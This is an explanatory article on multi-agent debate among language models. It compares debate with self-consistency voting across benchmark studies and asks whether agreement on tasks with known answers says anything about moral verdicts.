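# Multi-agent debate on tasks with known answers, and what it implies for moral questions

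## What is multi-agent debate, and why apply it to moral questions?

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several instances of a model answer the same question separately. Each then reads what the others wrote and revises its own answer, and this repeats for a few rounds. Researchers introduced the procedure to get better answers to arithmetic problems, school mathematics and questions of fact. These all come with an answer key, a record of the right answers that is independent of the debate, so anyone can score the result. More recently, people have applied the procedure to moral questions, which have no answer key. Examples include who was to blame in a quarrel and how a hospital should share out too few ventilators.

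In this literature, an *agent* is one model instance in a debate, and a *protocol* is the set of rules for who speaks when, what each agent sees, and how the final answer is decided. The agents are often copies of a single model. They can still disagree, because a language model chooses each word partly at random, so two copies may reason differently.

### The protocol, step by step

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out what has become the standard version, and they illustrated it with a word problem. A treasure chest contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? The working is short: 175 − 35 = 140 rubies, 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, and 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. Their model was gpt-3.5-turbo, from early 2023, which still slipped on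 problems that today's leading models find easy. The debate has two agents and goes like this:

1. Each agent solves the problem alone. Agent 2 does the sum above and gets 595. Agent 1 subtracts the 35 from the rubies instead of the diamonds, ends up with an unknown it cannot pin down, tries a few values, and settles on 40 rubies and 225 gems.
2. The experimenters' program copies each agent's full response, working included, into the other agent's next prompt, and requests an updated answer that uses the other solution as additional information.
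3. Each agent revises. Agent 1 now has the right number of rubies, 140, but carries its old mistake into the emeralds (2 × 140 − 35 = 245) and arrives at 560. Agent 2 stays at 595.
4. The exchange repeats. In the third round Agent 1 also answers 595.
5. The agents now agree, so 595 is the final answer. If they still disagreed after the last round, a vote would usually settle it.

In round two, Agent 1 redid the calculation and got part of it right. In round three, it said it agreed with the second agent but showed no working, so we can't tell from the transcript whether it found its error or just went along with the other answer.

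Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the procedure into a notation that makes its parts easy to pull apart. Write $y_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s answer after $t$ rounds of exchange. At $t = 0$ all the agents answer the question $x$ independently. From then on

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)}),$$

where $R_i^{(t)}$ is the set of answers from the previous round that agent $i$ can see, and $D$ stands for one round of reading and revising. After $T$ rounds a voting function $V$ returns the most common of the $N$ agents' answers, $V(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T})$. With $T = 0$ the debate drops out and a plain vote remains. (The numbering differs between papers: in the treasure-chest example, round one is the independent answers, which is $t = 0$ here.)

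Designers can vary nearly every part of this setup. Agents may see all the other answers, only some of them, or a summary that one central agent writes. They may answer simultaneously, as in the treasure-chest debate, or take turns, so that later agents in a round have read the earlier answers.

The word "debate" also names a different procedure. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI agents argue against each other in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. The agents compete and have no reason to agree, and the procedure works only if the better case tends to persuade the judge. Du and colleagues distinguish their own method from this. Multi-agent debate has no assigned sides and no outside judge. So even good evidence that judges choose well after hearing two advocates would be of little use in determining whether agents who read each other's answers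 move towards the truth.

### Self-consistency and majority voting

A much simpler alternative to debate is to sample one model several times on the same question and take the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model writes out its reasoning each time, without access to its other samples. If the samples end in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the method returns the answer $a$ for which the count $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is largest. The reasoning helps the model reach each answer, but only the final answers are counted.

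Suppose five samples on the treasure chest give 595, 225, 595, 560 and 665 (the last from doubling the diamonds instead of the rubies). The method returns 595, which has two of the five votes. Wang and colleagues conjectured that the method works because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers, as the three here do. On a standard set of school word problems, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 56.5% with a single line of reasoning in which it always took its most probable next word. Using the method with 40 samples per question raised that to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own text did not help, since that probability was about the same for right and wrong solutions.

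Majority voting is the same count applied more generally, to votes that may come from several agents or from different models. The name is slightly inaccurate, because the winning answer often gets less than half the votes, as 595 does above.

When Du and colleagues ran the treasure chest problem, the two agents gave different answers in round one, 225 and 595. A vote at that point would have tied, and the debate broke the tie correctly. But two agents over three rounds produce six responses, and the same compute could have produced six independent samples to vote on. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same amount of compute.

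Voting requires answers that a program can match against one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. When Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists, they left voting out of the comparison because no two biographies were alike enough to count as the same vote. Agents can vote on a moral question such as "Who was at fault?" if they choose from a fixed list of verdicts, but their reasons for those verdicts can't be tallied in the same way.

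### Convergence, consensus and correctness

The agents in the treasure-chest debate converge, reach consensus and get the correct answer, so these three outcomes are easy to confuse. *Convergence* means that the agents' answers move closer together. Here the gap between the two agents shrinks from 370 gems to 35 and then to zero. *Consensus* means that all the agents give the same answer, which happens only in round three. *Correctness* means that an answer matches the number of gems in the chest.

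Du and colleagues also printed debates that failed. Three of them, compared with the treasure chest example, show how far these can diverge. Each cell gives Agent 1's and Agent 2's answers, rounded for the concert example.

| Problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure chest | 225, 595 | 560, 595 | 595, 595 | 595 |
| Concert audience | 40, 38 | 38, 38 | 38, 38 | 40 |
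| Toy factory | 22, 2 | 7, 18 | 3.6, 3.6 | 18 |
| Socks and dishes | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 180 |

In the concert problem, someone reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. The true number is 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40, which Agent 1 found at first. Agent 2 instead subtracted 20% from 48, and Agent 1 switched to that method. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is a *subversion*, and the opposite change, which Agent 1 made in the treasure problem, is a *correction*. In the toy-factory problem, Agent 2 found the right answer in the second round, while the two still disagreed, but dropped it in the third to agree with Agent 1 on 3.6. In the last problem, both agents left out one person's 60 dishes from the start. They agreed from the first round, so there was no convergence, and neither had a competing answer to consider.

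Without the last column, the treasure chest and concert debates look alike: two agents start with different answers, one changes its answer, and they agree. The tone of the transcripts doesn't distinguish them either, since Du and colleagues observed that agents who agreed on a wrong answer would affirm it confidently. Even the speed of agreement depends partly on the instructions, because agents reached consensus sooner when the prompt encouraged them to adapt to one another. The debate itself shows whether agents converge and reach consensus, but judging whether they are correct requires the answer key or some other access to the truth that doesn't depend on their agreement.

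### Why take this to moral questions?

Part of the reason is practical. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, point out that developers are already exploring systems of several models for arbitration, mental health support and dispute resolution. In such work, nobody can check the output against a known truth. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran debates on 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The agents chose among five verdicts, read each other's explanations, and continued until they agreed or had completed four rounds. The default instructions made determining the correct verdict their "number one priority". The procedure is the same as in the treasure-chest debate, but there is no known answer to compare the verdict with.

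Some people who have models debate ethics don't expect them to find the answer. *Press Replay on Ethics*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes ADEPT, a system in which model "personas" such as a utilitarian, an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate argue over rules for allocating ventilators and then vote. Its designer calls it a laboratory for moral reasoning and says it is not an oracle. Others hope for more. *What I Learned by Making Four AIs Debate Human Ethics*, a 2025 forum post, describes putting about 120 prompts on the foundations of ethics to four commercial chatbots. Its author found that they stressed similar things and wrote, "That convergence gave me hope."

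The larger hope rests on a respectable idea about moral reasoning, which the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971 and called *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory. Suppose someone holds the principle that average well-being should be as high as possible, which fits their judgments about vaccination and giving to charity. Then they meet an argument that eugenics could raise average well-being, and they find the conclusion plainly wrong. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) lists four possible responses: keep the principle and ignore the intuition, put the case aside for later, change the principle, or allow cases to fit it more loosely. The person works through further cases in the same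 way until their principles and judgments agree. In the *narrow* version, the principles mostly tidy up the judgments the person started with. In the *wide* version, which Rawls favoured, everything is open to revision, and the person should consider every principle and argument that might bear on the matter, though Rawls doubted that anyone could.

A debate among models looks like a way to take reflective equilibrium further. The other agents supply cases and objections that one line of reasoning would have missed, and every agent can adjust its views in each round. Computer simulations in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) give some encouragement, since going back and forth between commitments and theory could improve the commitments. But the resemblance is limited, because reflective equilibrium requires one thinker's views to fit together, whereas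 a debate stops when several agents give the same verdict on one case, whatever they would say about other cases.

Thinkers who each reach equilibrium also may not reach the same one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated agents who reflect alone, and the agents' views tended to diverge. Shared intuitions, starting principles and ways of handling conflicts reduced the divergence but didn't reliably eliminate it. They concluded that where real communities do agree, interaction between people probably helps produce that agreement. This is encouraging for debate, which consists of interaction, but it raises the worry from the concert problem again, because interaction can produce agreement either through good argument or through one party giving way.

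A second line of thought comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on the values people want them to have. Christiano argued that an AI disposed to accept correction need not start with exactly the right preferences, because it would know that its overseer wants those preferences improved. Such an AI would be in a *basin of attraction*, a region of starting points from which a process leads to the same end. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a forum post replying to Christiano, asks whether moral values have such a basin too. If they do, reasoners who begin with somewhat distorted values, for example from overweighting a current ideology, could still reach the correct ones, and models with slightly different values might converge on them. The post leaves the question open. One distortion it lists is a lack of interest in arguments against one's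 own moral beliefs, which would disable the process meant to correct the others. A commenter added that the process might have several stable end points, some of them bad.

*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, another forum post, draws the opposite lesson from the same philosophy. It warns against counting on universal moral agreement and recommends reflective equilibrium instead. The method does not settle which lesson is right. It does not guarantee that different people will reach the same conclusions, and Rawls presented it without assuming that objective moral truths exist.

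Does the record on tasks with known answers support the hope that models can debate their way to the right moral answers? We can't test that hope directly by counting how often debate moves models from a wrong moral verdict to a right one, but we can do this for arithmetic and factual questions. A procedure is *truth-tracking* if it changes wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Several years of experiments with answer keys bear on whether multi-agent debate is truth-tracking, under what conditions, and whether it achieves anything that a vote would not. Debate may work differently on moral questions than on arithmetic. But if agents talk each other out of the correct answer, 40, on a problem that needs a single division, their agreement about blame needs further support before it counts for much.

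## What gains did the first experiments report?

Du and colleagues tested debate on six tasks, using copies of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) as the agents. They posted the results in May 2023 and published a revised version, with more baselines, in 2024. The main experiments used three agents and two rounds. The agents again answered independently in the first round, so they read each other's work only once, and each debate took six responses.

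Three of the tasks tested reasoning. The arithmetic problems combined six random numbers up to 30, as in 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. The grade-school problems came from GSM8K, a standard collection of word problems. In the chess task, the model read the opening of a grandmaster game and chose White's 14th move, which the chess engine Stockfish scored. The other three tasks tested factual accuracy. The agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and named a legal square for a chess piece to move to.

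The table below shows the 2024 results. In the self-reflection baseline, a single agent checks its own answer once. The last column is calculated from the printed figures.

| Task | Single agent | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 6.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grade-school maths (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 | 4.0 ± 5.2 |
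| Chess moves (engine score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 | 17.7 ± 9.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 | |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 | 4.1 ± 6.6 |
| Chess move validity (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 | 9.2 ± 4.0 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which estimate how much a score would typically vary with a different set of questions. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

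Debate beat a single agent on every task, by 7 to 16 percentage points on the five scored in percentages. Its lead over voting is smaller and much less certain. On grade-school maths the lead is four questions in a hundred, about one standard error of either score, and it is about the same on MMLU. It exceeds two standard errors only on move validity. The last column probably overstates the uncertainty a little, because the methods answered the same questions and would have tended to miss the same ones. Debate also beat voting in all five comparisons, which is some evidence that its advantage is real.

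Du and colleagues repeated the grade-school comparison on two more sets of problems, and debate scored higher than voting on both, 81% to 76% and 84% to 76%. Pooling the three sets gives 83.3% for debate and 77.7% for voting, a lead of 5.7 points with a standard error of about 3.2. The pooled result is better evidence than the headline figure, but the lead disappeared on the full test set of 1,319 problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that debate scored slightly lower on that set than a vote among the same number of responses.

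The samples were small. Du and colleagues report using 100 questions for each task except chess moves, which had 300 games, and biographies, for which they compiled facts about 524 people. However, the errors printed for move validity would fit about 300 questions better than 100, and their released code generates biographies for only 40 people. ChatGPT also graded the biographies, by judging whether each one was consistent with facts from Wikipedia. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found that 93 were right.

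### How strong was the voting baseline?

Voting looked weaker in the 2023 version, where it scored 69.0% on arithmetic, almost 13 points behind debate. Du and colleagues ran no vote on any of the three factual tasks. Votes couldn't be counted for biographies, but they could easily have been counted for MMLU, which is multiple choice. Du and colleagues also didn't state how many samples they used in the votes they did run. Huang and colleagues took the number to be three, half as many as a debate uses.

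The 2024 version added voting results for MMLU and move validity, and stated that voting used six samples to match the computation used in a debate. It also gave a new voting score of 75.0% on arithmetic, which cuts debate's lead there by almost half. The reason for the change isn't clear. Extra samples might explain it, but the voting score on grade-school math is 81.0% in both versions.

Voting and debate each used six responses per question, but the total number of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) sometimes differed. On arithmetic the totals were similar, at 564 per question for voting and 548 for debate. On grade-school maths voting produced more, 660 against 524. On chess moves debate produced about 200 and voting only 49, so part of debate's advantage there may come from writing out more reasoning. These counts exclude the text that debaters have to read.

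A larger comparison is more favourable to debate. Du and colleagues compared ten agents debating for two rounds, which makes 20 responses, with a vote among 50 responses. Debate scored 96% on arithmetic, 89% on grade-school maths and 71% on MMLU, and the vote scored 92%, 85% and 67%. The gaps are again only four questions in a hundred, but here the vote used more than twice as many responses as debate. Increasing the vote from six responses to 50 didn't improve the MMLU score, but it raised the arithmetic score from 75% to 92%, well above three debaters' score.

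Debate also beat voting with models other than ChatGPT. The stronger GPT-4 scored 88% on MMLU with debate and 84% with voting. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, it scored 56% with debate and 45% with voting. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, scored much lower but also did a few points better with debate than with voting.

### Signs that debate did more than count votes

In one arithmetic debate, three agents had to work out 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, which is 160. Their first answers were 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's working, all three answered 160. A vote among the first answers couldn't have produced this result, because no agent had proposed it. Du and colleagues say they found many cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the debate reached the right one. They don't say how many, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from these cases.

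Two further comparisons suggest that, at least on these samples, reading each other's reasoning helped the agents more than a second attempt alone would have. When several agents each checked their own answer and then voted, they scored 76% on arithmetic, 80% on grade-school maths and 65% on MMLU, about the same as a plain vote. When debaters saw the other agents' final answers without the reasoning, accuracy fell on all three tasks. On MMLU it dropped from 71.1% to 63.0%, no better than a single agent.

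The agents usually ended up agreeing. They reached consensus on 88.6% of grade-school maths questions, about 89% of arithmetic and MMLU questions, and 96.0% of move-validity questions. Du and colleagues called the agents "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback might be the cause. Llama's results on MMLU are consistent with that suggestion. The chat version, which had such training, reached consensus on every question, while the version without it did so on 74.3%.

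The agents often agreed on wrong answers. On move validity, they agreed 96% of the time but were right 45% of the time, so they must have agreed on an illegal move in about half the questions. The chat version of Llama reached perfect consensus on MMLU but got 47.7% of the answers right.

Debate improved answers more when the prompt made agents slower to agree. Du and colleagues compared a prompt telling agents to base their revised answer on the others' opinions with one telling them to treat those opinions as "additional advice". After three rounds on grade-school problems, the first prompt had produced 96.1% consensus and the second 92.3%, but the second gave more accurate final answers. This suggests that agreement itself was not what improved the answers. A plausible explanation is that agents that give in quickly have less chance to find a mistake, whether their own or another agent's.

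When many copies of the model gave the same answer to a factual question, it was also very difficult to talk one of them out of it, but when the copies disagreed, they changed their answers quickly. Asking the agents how confident they were was less informative, because they reported high confidence in everything. Du and colleagues therefore proposed "ease of persuasion" as a measure of a model's confidence, though a confident model can still be wrong.

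### Opposed debaters and a judge

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, addressed a different problem. They observed that once a model has settled on an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea, even when the answer is wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought". To counter it, they had one debater propose an answer and instructed a second to disagree and give its own. After each round, a judge, also a language model, decided whether the debaters had reached a correct solution. If they hadn't after three rounds, the judge extracted an answer from the discussion. Their method is closer to debating before a judge than to Du and colleagues' procedure.

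The main test was a set of 200 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and back down at 3, what is her average speed? Averaging the two speeds gives 2, but she spends three times as long going up, so the right answer is 1.5. GPT-3.5 got 26.0% of the questions right when it answered directly, 28.0% when it reasoned step by step, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 got 51.0% right without debate.

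The self-consistency baseline may have been unusually weak here. Liang and colleagues don't give the number of samples, and they say they ran their experiments at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's output. If they sampled the voters at that setting too, the answers would have been almost identical, leaving little to vote on. However, debate generated only about two and a half times as many tokens as one step-by-step answer, fewer than a vote among three such answers would need.

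They also tested translation of ambiguous Chinese sentences, such as one in which to "eat up" an enemy division means to destroy it. Professional translators rated the output from 1 to 5. On the 200 sentences with an ambiguous word, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.14 alone, 3.43 with self-reflection and 3.78 with debate, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4. Using a separate quality-scoring tool to pick the best of four samples gave only 3.16. The other 800 sentences fell into two groups, on which debate improved on GPT-3.5 alone by 0.24 and 0.10.

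Some resistance also helped translation, as it had with the stubborn prompts. Translations were rated highest when debaters were told they need not fully agree, and lower when they had to disagree on every point. Adding a third or fourth debater also lowered the ratings.

It is unclear how well this format works outside the tasks chosen for it. On grade-school maths, Liang and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from 70.2% with step-by-step reasoning to 73.8% with debate. When Du and colleagues tried the same format on grade-school maths, it scored 61.0%, far below their single agent's 77.0%. It also scored below a single agent on arithmetic and MMLU. These conflicting results suggest that details of implementation matter a lot.

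### Different models and weighted votes

Du and colleagues briefly tried a debate between ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. On 20 grade-school problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and together they solved 17. In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) built a protocol around debate between different models, with ChatGPT, Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 as the three agents.

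Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. In the discussion, each agent sees everyone's answers, grouped by what they say, with the explanations and confidences. It also sees a few solved examples in which a human explanation had changed another agent's wrong answer to the right one. These are supposed to teach it how to convince that agent. Discussion ends at consensus or after three rounds, and the protocol returns

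$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is a majority vote in which agent $i$'s vote counts $f(p_i)$, an adjusted version of its stated confidence $p_i$. Models tend to claim high confidence whether or not they are right, so $f$ spreads the high values apart. A confidence of 1 counts as 1.0, 0.95 as 0.8, 0.85 as 0.5 and 0.7 as 0.3. One agent that is certain of "yes" therefore outvotes two that say "no" with confidences of 0.85 and 0.7, by 1.0 to 0.8.

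Chen and colleagues compared ReConcile with single models, self-reflection, self-consistency and two kinds of debate among copies of one model, including Du and colleagues' method. They used 100 questions per benchmark and averaged the results of at least three runs. Self-consistency used the same average number of model calls as ReConcile. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, CommonsenseQA covers common sense, and AQuA covers algebra.

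| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Claude 2 alone | ChatGPT self-consistency | ChatGPT debate | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 85.3 |
| AQuA | 60.3 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Date understanding | 78.7 | 69.3 | 68.0 | 86.7 |

ReConcile has the highest score in every row. Ordinary debate among ChatGPT copies scores 83.0% on GSM8K, close to the 85.0% in the original experiments, but it trails self-consistency on three of the five benchmarks.

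The comparison with self-consistency is not entirely fair, because all the votes came from ChatGPT. On date understanding, Claude 2 alone beat ChatGPT's vote by more than nine points, so any team that included Claude 2 had an advantage before any discussion. A better baseline would be a vote among the same three models before they discuss the question. Chen and colleagues report this for StrategyQA, where the weighted vote scored 74.3% before discussion, 77.0% after one round and 79.0% after two, with no further gain from a third.

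Discussion therefore added almost five points on this benchmark, but much of the benefit may depend on the human explanations. Without them, ReConcile scored 74.5% on StrategyQA, while self-consistency with nine ChatGPT samples scored 74.7%. ReConcile had its largest lead on the date questions, which came with no human explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report a vote before discussion for that task.

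## Does debate beat voting among independent answers at equal cost?

How well debate performs depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), standard debate beat a single agent on most datasets, whether that agent answered directly or reasoned step by step. But debate uses more compute than a single answer, so the useful comparison is with a vote among independent answers that uses the same amount.

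### What counts as equal cost

If $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, counting the opening round of independent answers, they write $KT$ responses. They also read one another's responses, and reading uses compute too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent samples one debate could have paid for. Suppose one sample uses $c_p$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of response. The debate's prompts and responses then take $KT(c_p + \ell)$ tokens. In each of the $T-1$ later rounds, each of the $K$ agents also reads $K-1$ responses of length $\ell$, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

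$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c_p + \ell},$$

where $r$ is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself.

With three agents, three rounds, and responses as long as the prompt, $r = 0.5$ and $k = 9 + 2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 15$. The debate produces nine responses but uses as many tokens as a vote among 15 samples. With five agents, it uses as many as 35 samples, and the number rises further if responses are longer or agents reread the whole transcript. Du and colleagues' main setup has three agents and two rounds. Under the same assumption about response length, each debate uses as many tokens as nine samples, so their six-sample votes would have used fewer tokens than the debates.

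Measured in money rather than tokens, the debate probably costs less than 15 samples, because providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes. The debate may take longer, though, because each round has to wait for the one before, while a computer can draw all the samples for a vote at once.

A comparison can be informative even if debate and voting don't use exactly the same amount of compute. If voting does as well as a debate that used more, the discussion didn't justify the extra compute. But to show that discussion adds something, a debate has to beat a vote that used at least as much compute as it did.

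### How settings and prompts change the result

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to compare debate with methods that need less compute on seven benchmarks. The debate protocols included Du and colleagues' method and Liang and colleagues' debate before a judge. The other methods included self-consistency and Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples and takes a vote among its step-by-step answers.

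Each method had many settings, such as the number of agents, the number of rounds and the wording of the prompts. At its best settings, Du and colleagues' method scored 64% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 60% for self-consistency and 65% for Medprompt. On clinical questions from MMLU, it scored 73%, compared with 78% for self-consistency. The figures for one benchmark are inconsistent, because self-consistency's median score is higher than its best. On the other six benchmarks, debate at its best settings scored higher than self-consistency on one, tied on two and scored lower on three. At median settings, it scored higher on two and lower on four.

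Debate before a judge did worse, on average leaving accuracy lower than that of the first debater's opening answer. Smit and colleagues attributed this to the second debater's instructions to disagree even with a right answer. They also tested it on 50 of Liang and colleagues' trick questions, now with two options each, and its median score was 50%, the same as guessing.

Smit and colleagues suggested that debate might be harder to tune rather than inherently worse. The evidence for this is mixed, because self-consistency's scores also varied a lot with its settings. A better test was to choose each method's settings on some benchmarks and score it on another of the same kind. In that test, nearly every method beat a single agent on medical questions, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. On non-medical questions, Du and colleagues' debate method scored below a single agent.

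They also found that adjusting how readily the agents agree could make debate outperform every non-debate method they tried. But finding the right level requires questions with known answers, and settings that suit one benchmark may not suit another. Someone running a debate on moral questions has no known answers to tune against, so scores at untuned settings are probably the better guide to how well their debate would perform.

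In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters). None of the methods clearly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and self-consistency usually did better still. Adding agents or rounds rarely changed the outcome.

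However, the comparison was biased towards voting, because the single agents and the voters were told to think step by step but the agents in Du and colleagues' method were not. Zhang and colleagues added the instruction in a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini. The table shows those results beside the main ones, leaving out two programming benchmarks where votes can't be counted. The means are calculated from the rows.

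| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | One agent, step by step | Self-consistency | Debate | Debate, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 84.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 65.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| AGIEval (admission tests) | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
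| MATH | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Mean | 79.0 | 80.4 | 77.7 | 80.5 |

One instruction raised debate's score on MMLU by more than nine points and brought its average level with self-consistency, so most of debate's apparent deficit on this model came from the prompt. This doesn't show that debate is better than voting, but the low win rates in the main experiment are weaker evidence against discussion than they seem.

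The results also differed between models. Even without the instruction, debate among copies of the larger Llama beat self-consistency on six of these seven benchmarks, mostly by about a point. The widest gap was on GSM8K, where debate scored 88% and self-consistency scored 83%. But a single step-by-step answer scored 92% there, so something other than a lack of discussion seems to have lowered self-consistency's score. With the smaller Llama and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, self-consistency beat debate on all seven.

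### Counting the debaters' own first votes

Choi and colleagues avoided the problem with prompts by taking both results from the same agents. Five agents answered a question independently, and their vote was the baseline. Then the agents debated and voted again. The prompts, the model and the starting answers were identical, so any difference between the two votes came from the discussion. The first vote required five responses, compared with 15 for a vote after two rounds of debate.

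They ran this on seven benchmarks. HellaSwag asks how a passage continues, and HH-RLHF asks which of two chatbot replies people preferred. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B when every agent could see all the others:

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Single agent | Vote, no debate | Vote after 2 exchanges | Vote after 5 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
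| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 47.6 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 48.7 | 49.7 | 50.7 |
| Mean | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |

Voting without debate averaged 76.9%, while the best debate averaged 73.8%. Choi and colleagues also tried letting agents see only some of the other agents' answers, or having a central agent combine the answers, but neither did better. On arithmetic, the agents' first votes were right 99% of the time, but two exchanges made them less accurate than a single agent.

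Arithmetic also accounts for most of the gap. Without it, debate after two exchanges averaged 73.4% and the plain vote 73.2%, and debate was slightly ahead on four of the six remaining benchmarks. Du and colleagues found that debate helped with similar sums, so its collapse on arithmetic here may be partly due to this particular model or its prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting's lead was more general. Voting averaged 72.4% across the seven benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for the best debate and 62.0% for a single agent. Without arithmetic, voting still led the fully connected debate by about 2.5 points. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 94.3% on GSM8K with voting and at most 94.0% with debate.

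These results show that tripling the number of responses through discussion usually didn't improve accuracy, but they don't show that discussion always does harm. For the same money, a vote could have used ten more samples. Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which discussion leaves an agent, on average, as likely to be right as it was before.

HH-RLHF is the benchmark closest to a question of values, since its answer key records people's preferences. Every method scored about 50% on it, the same as guessing between two replies. Neither debate nor voting could help much when the individual agents were themselves close to chance.

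### Equal responses, equal tokens

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate and voting using nine responses each. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, while voting used nine independent samples from the same model. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4, Phi-4 and Llama 4. Several were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The table gives averages over all 23 models.

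| Task (accuracy, %) | Single agent | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| Biographies (claims supported) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single agent on most tasks, as it had in the original experiments. It did about as well as voting among nine independent answers on arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, but scored 2.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debaters also reread a growing transcript. Including the text read, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as voting, and it took 1.6 times as long.

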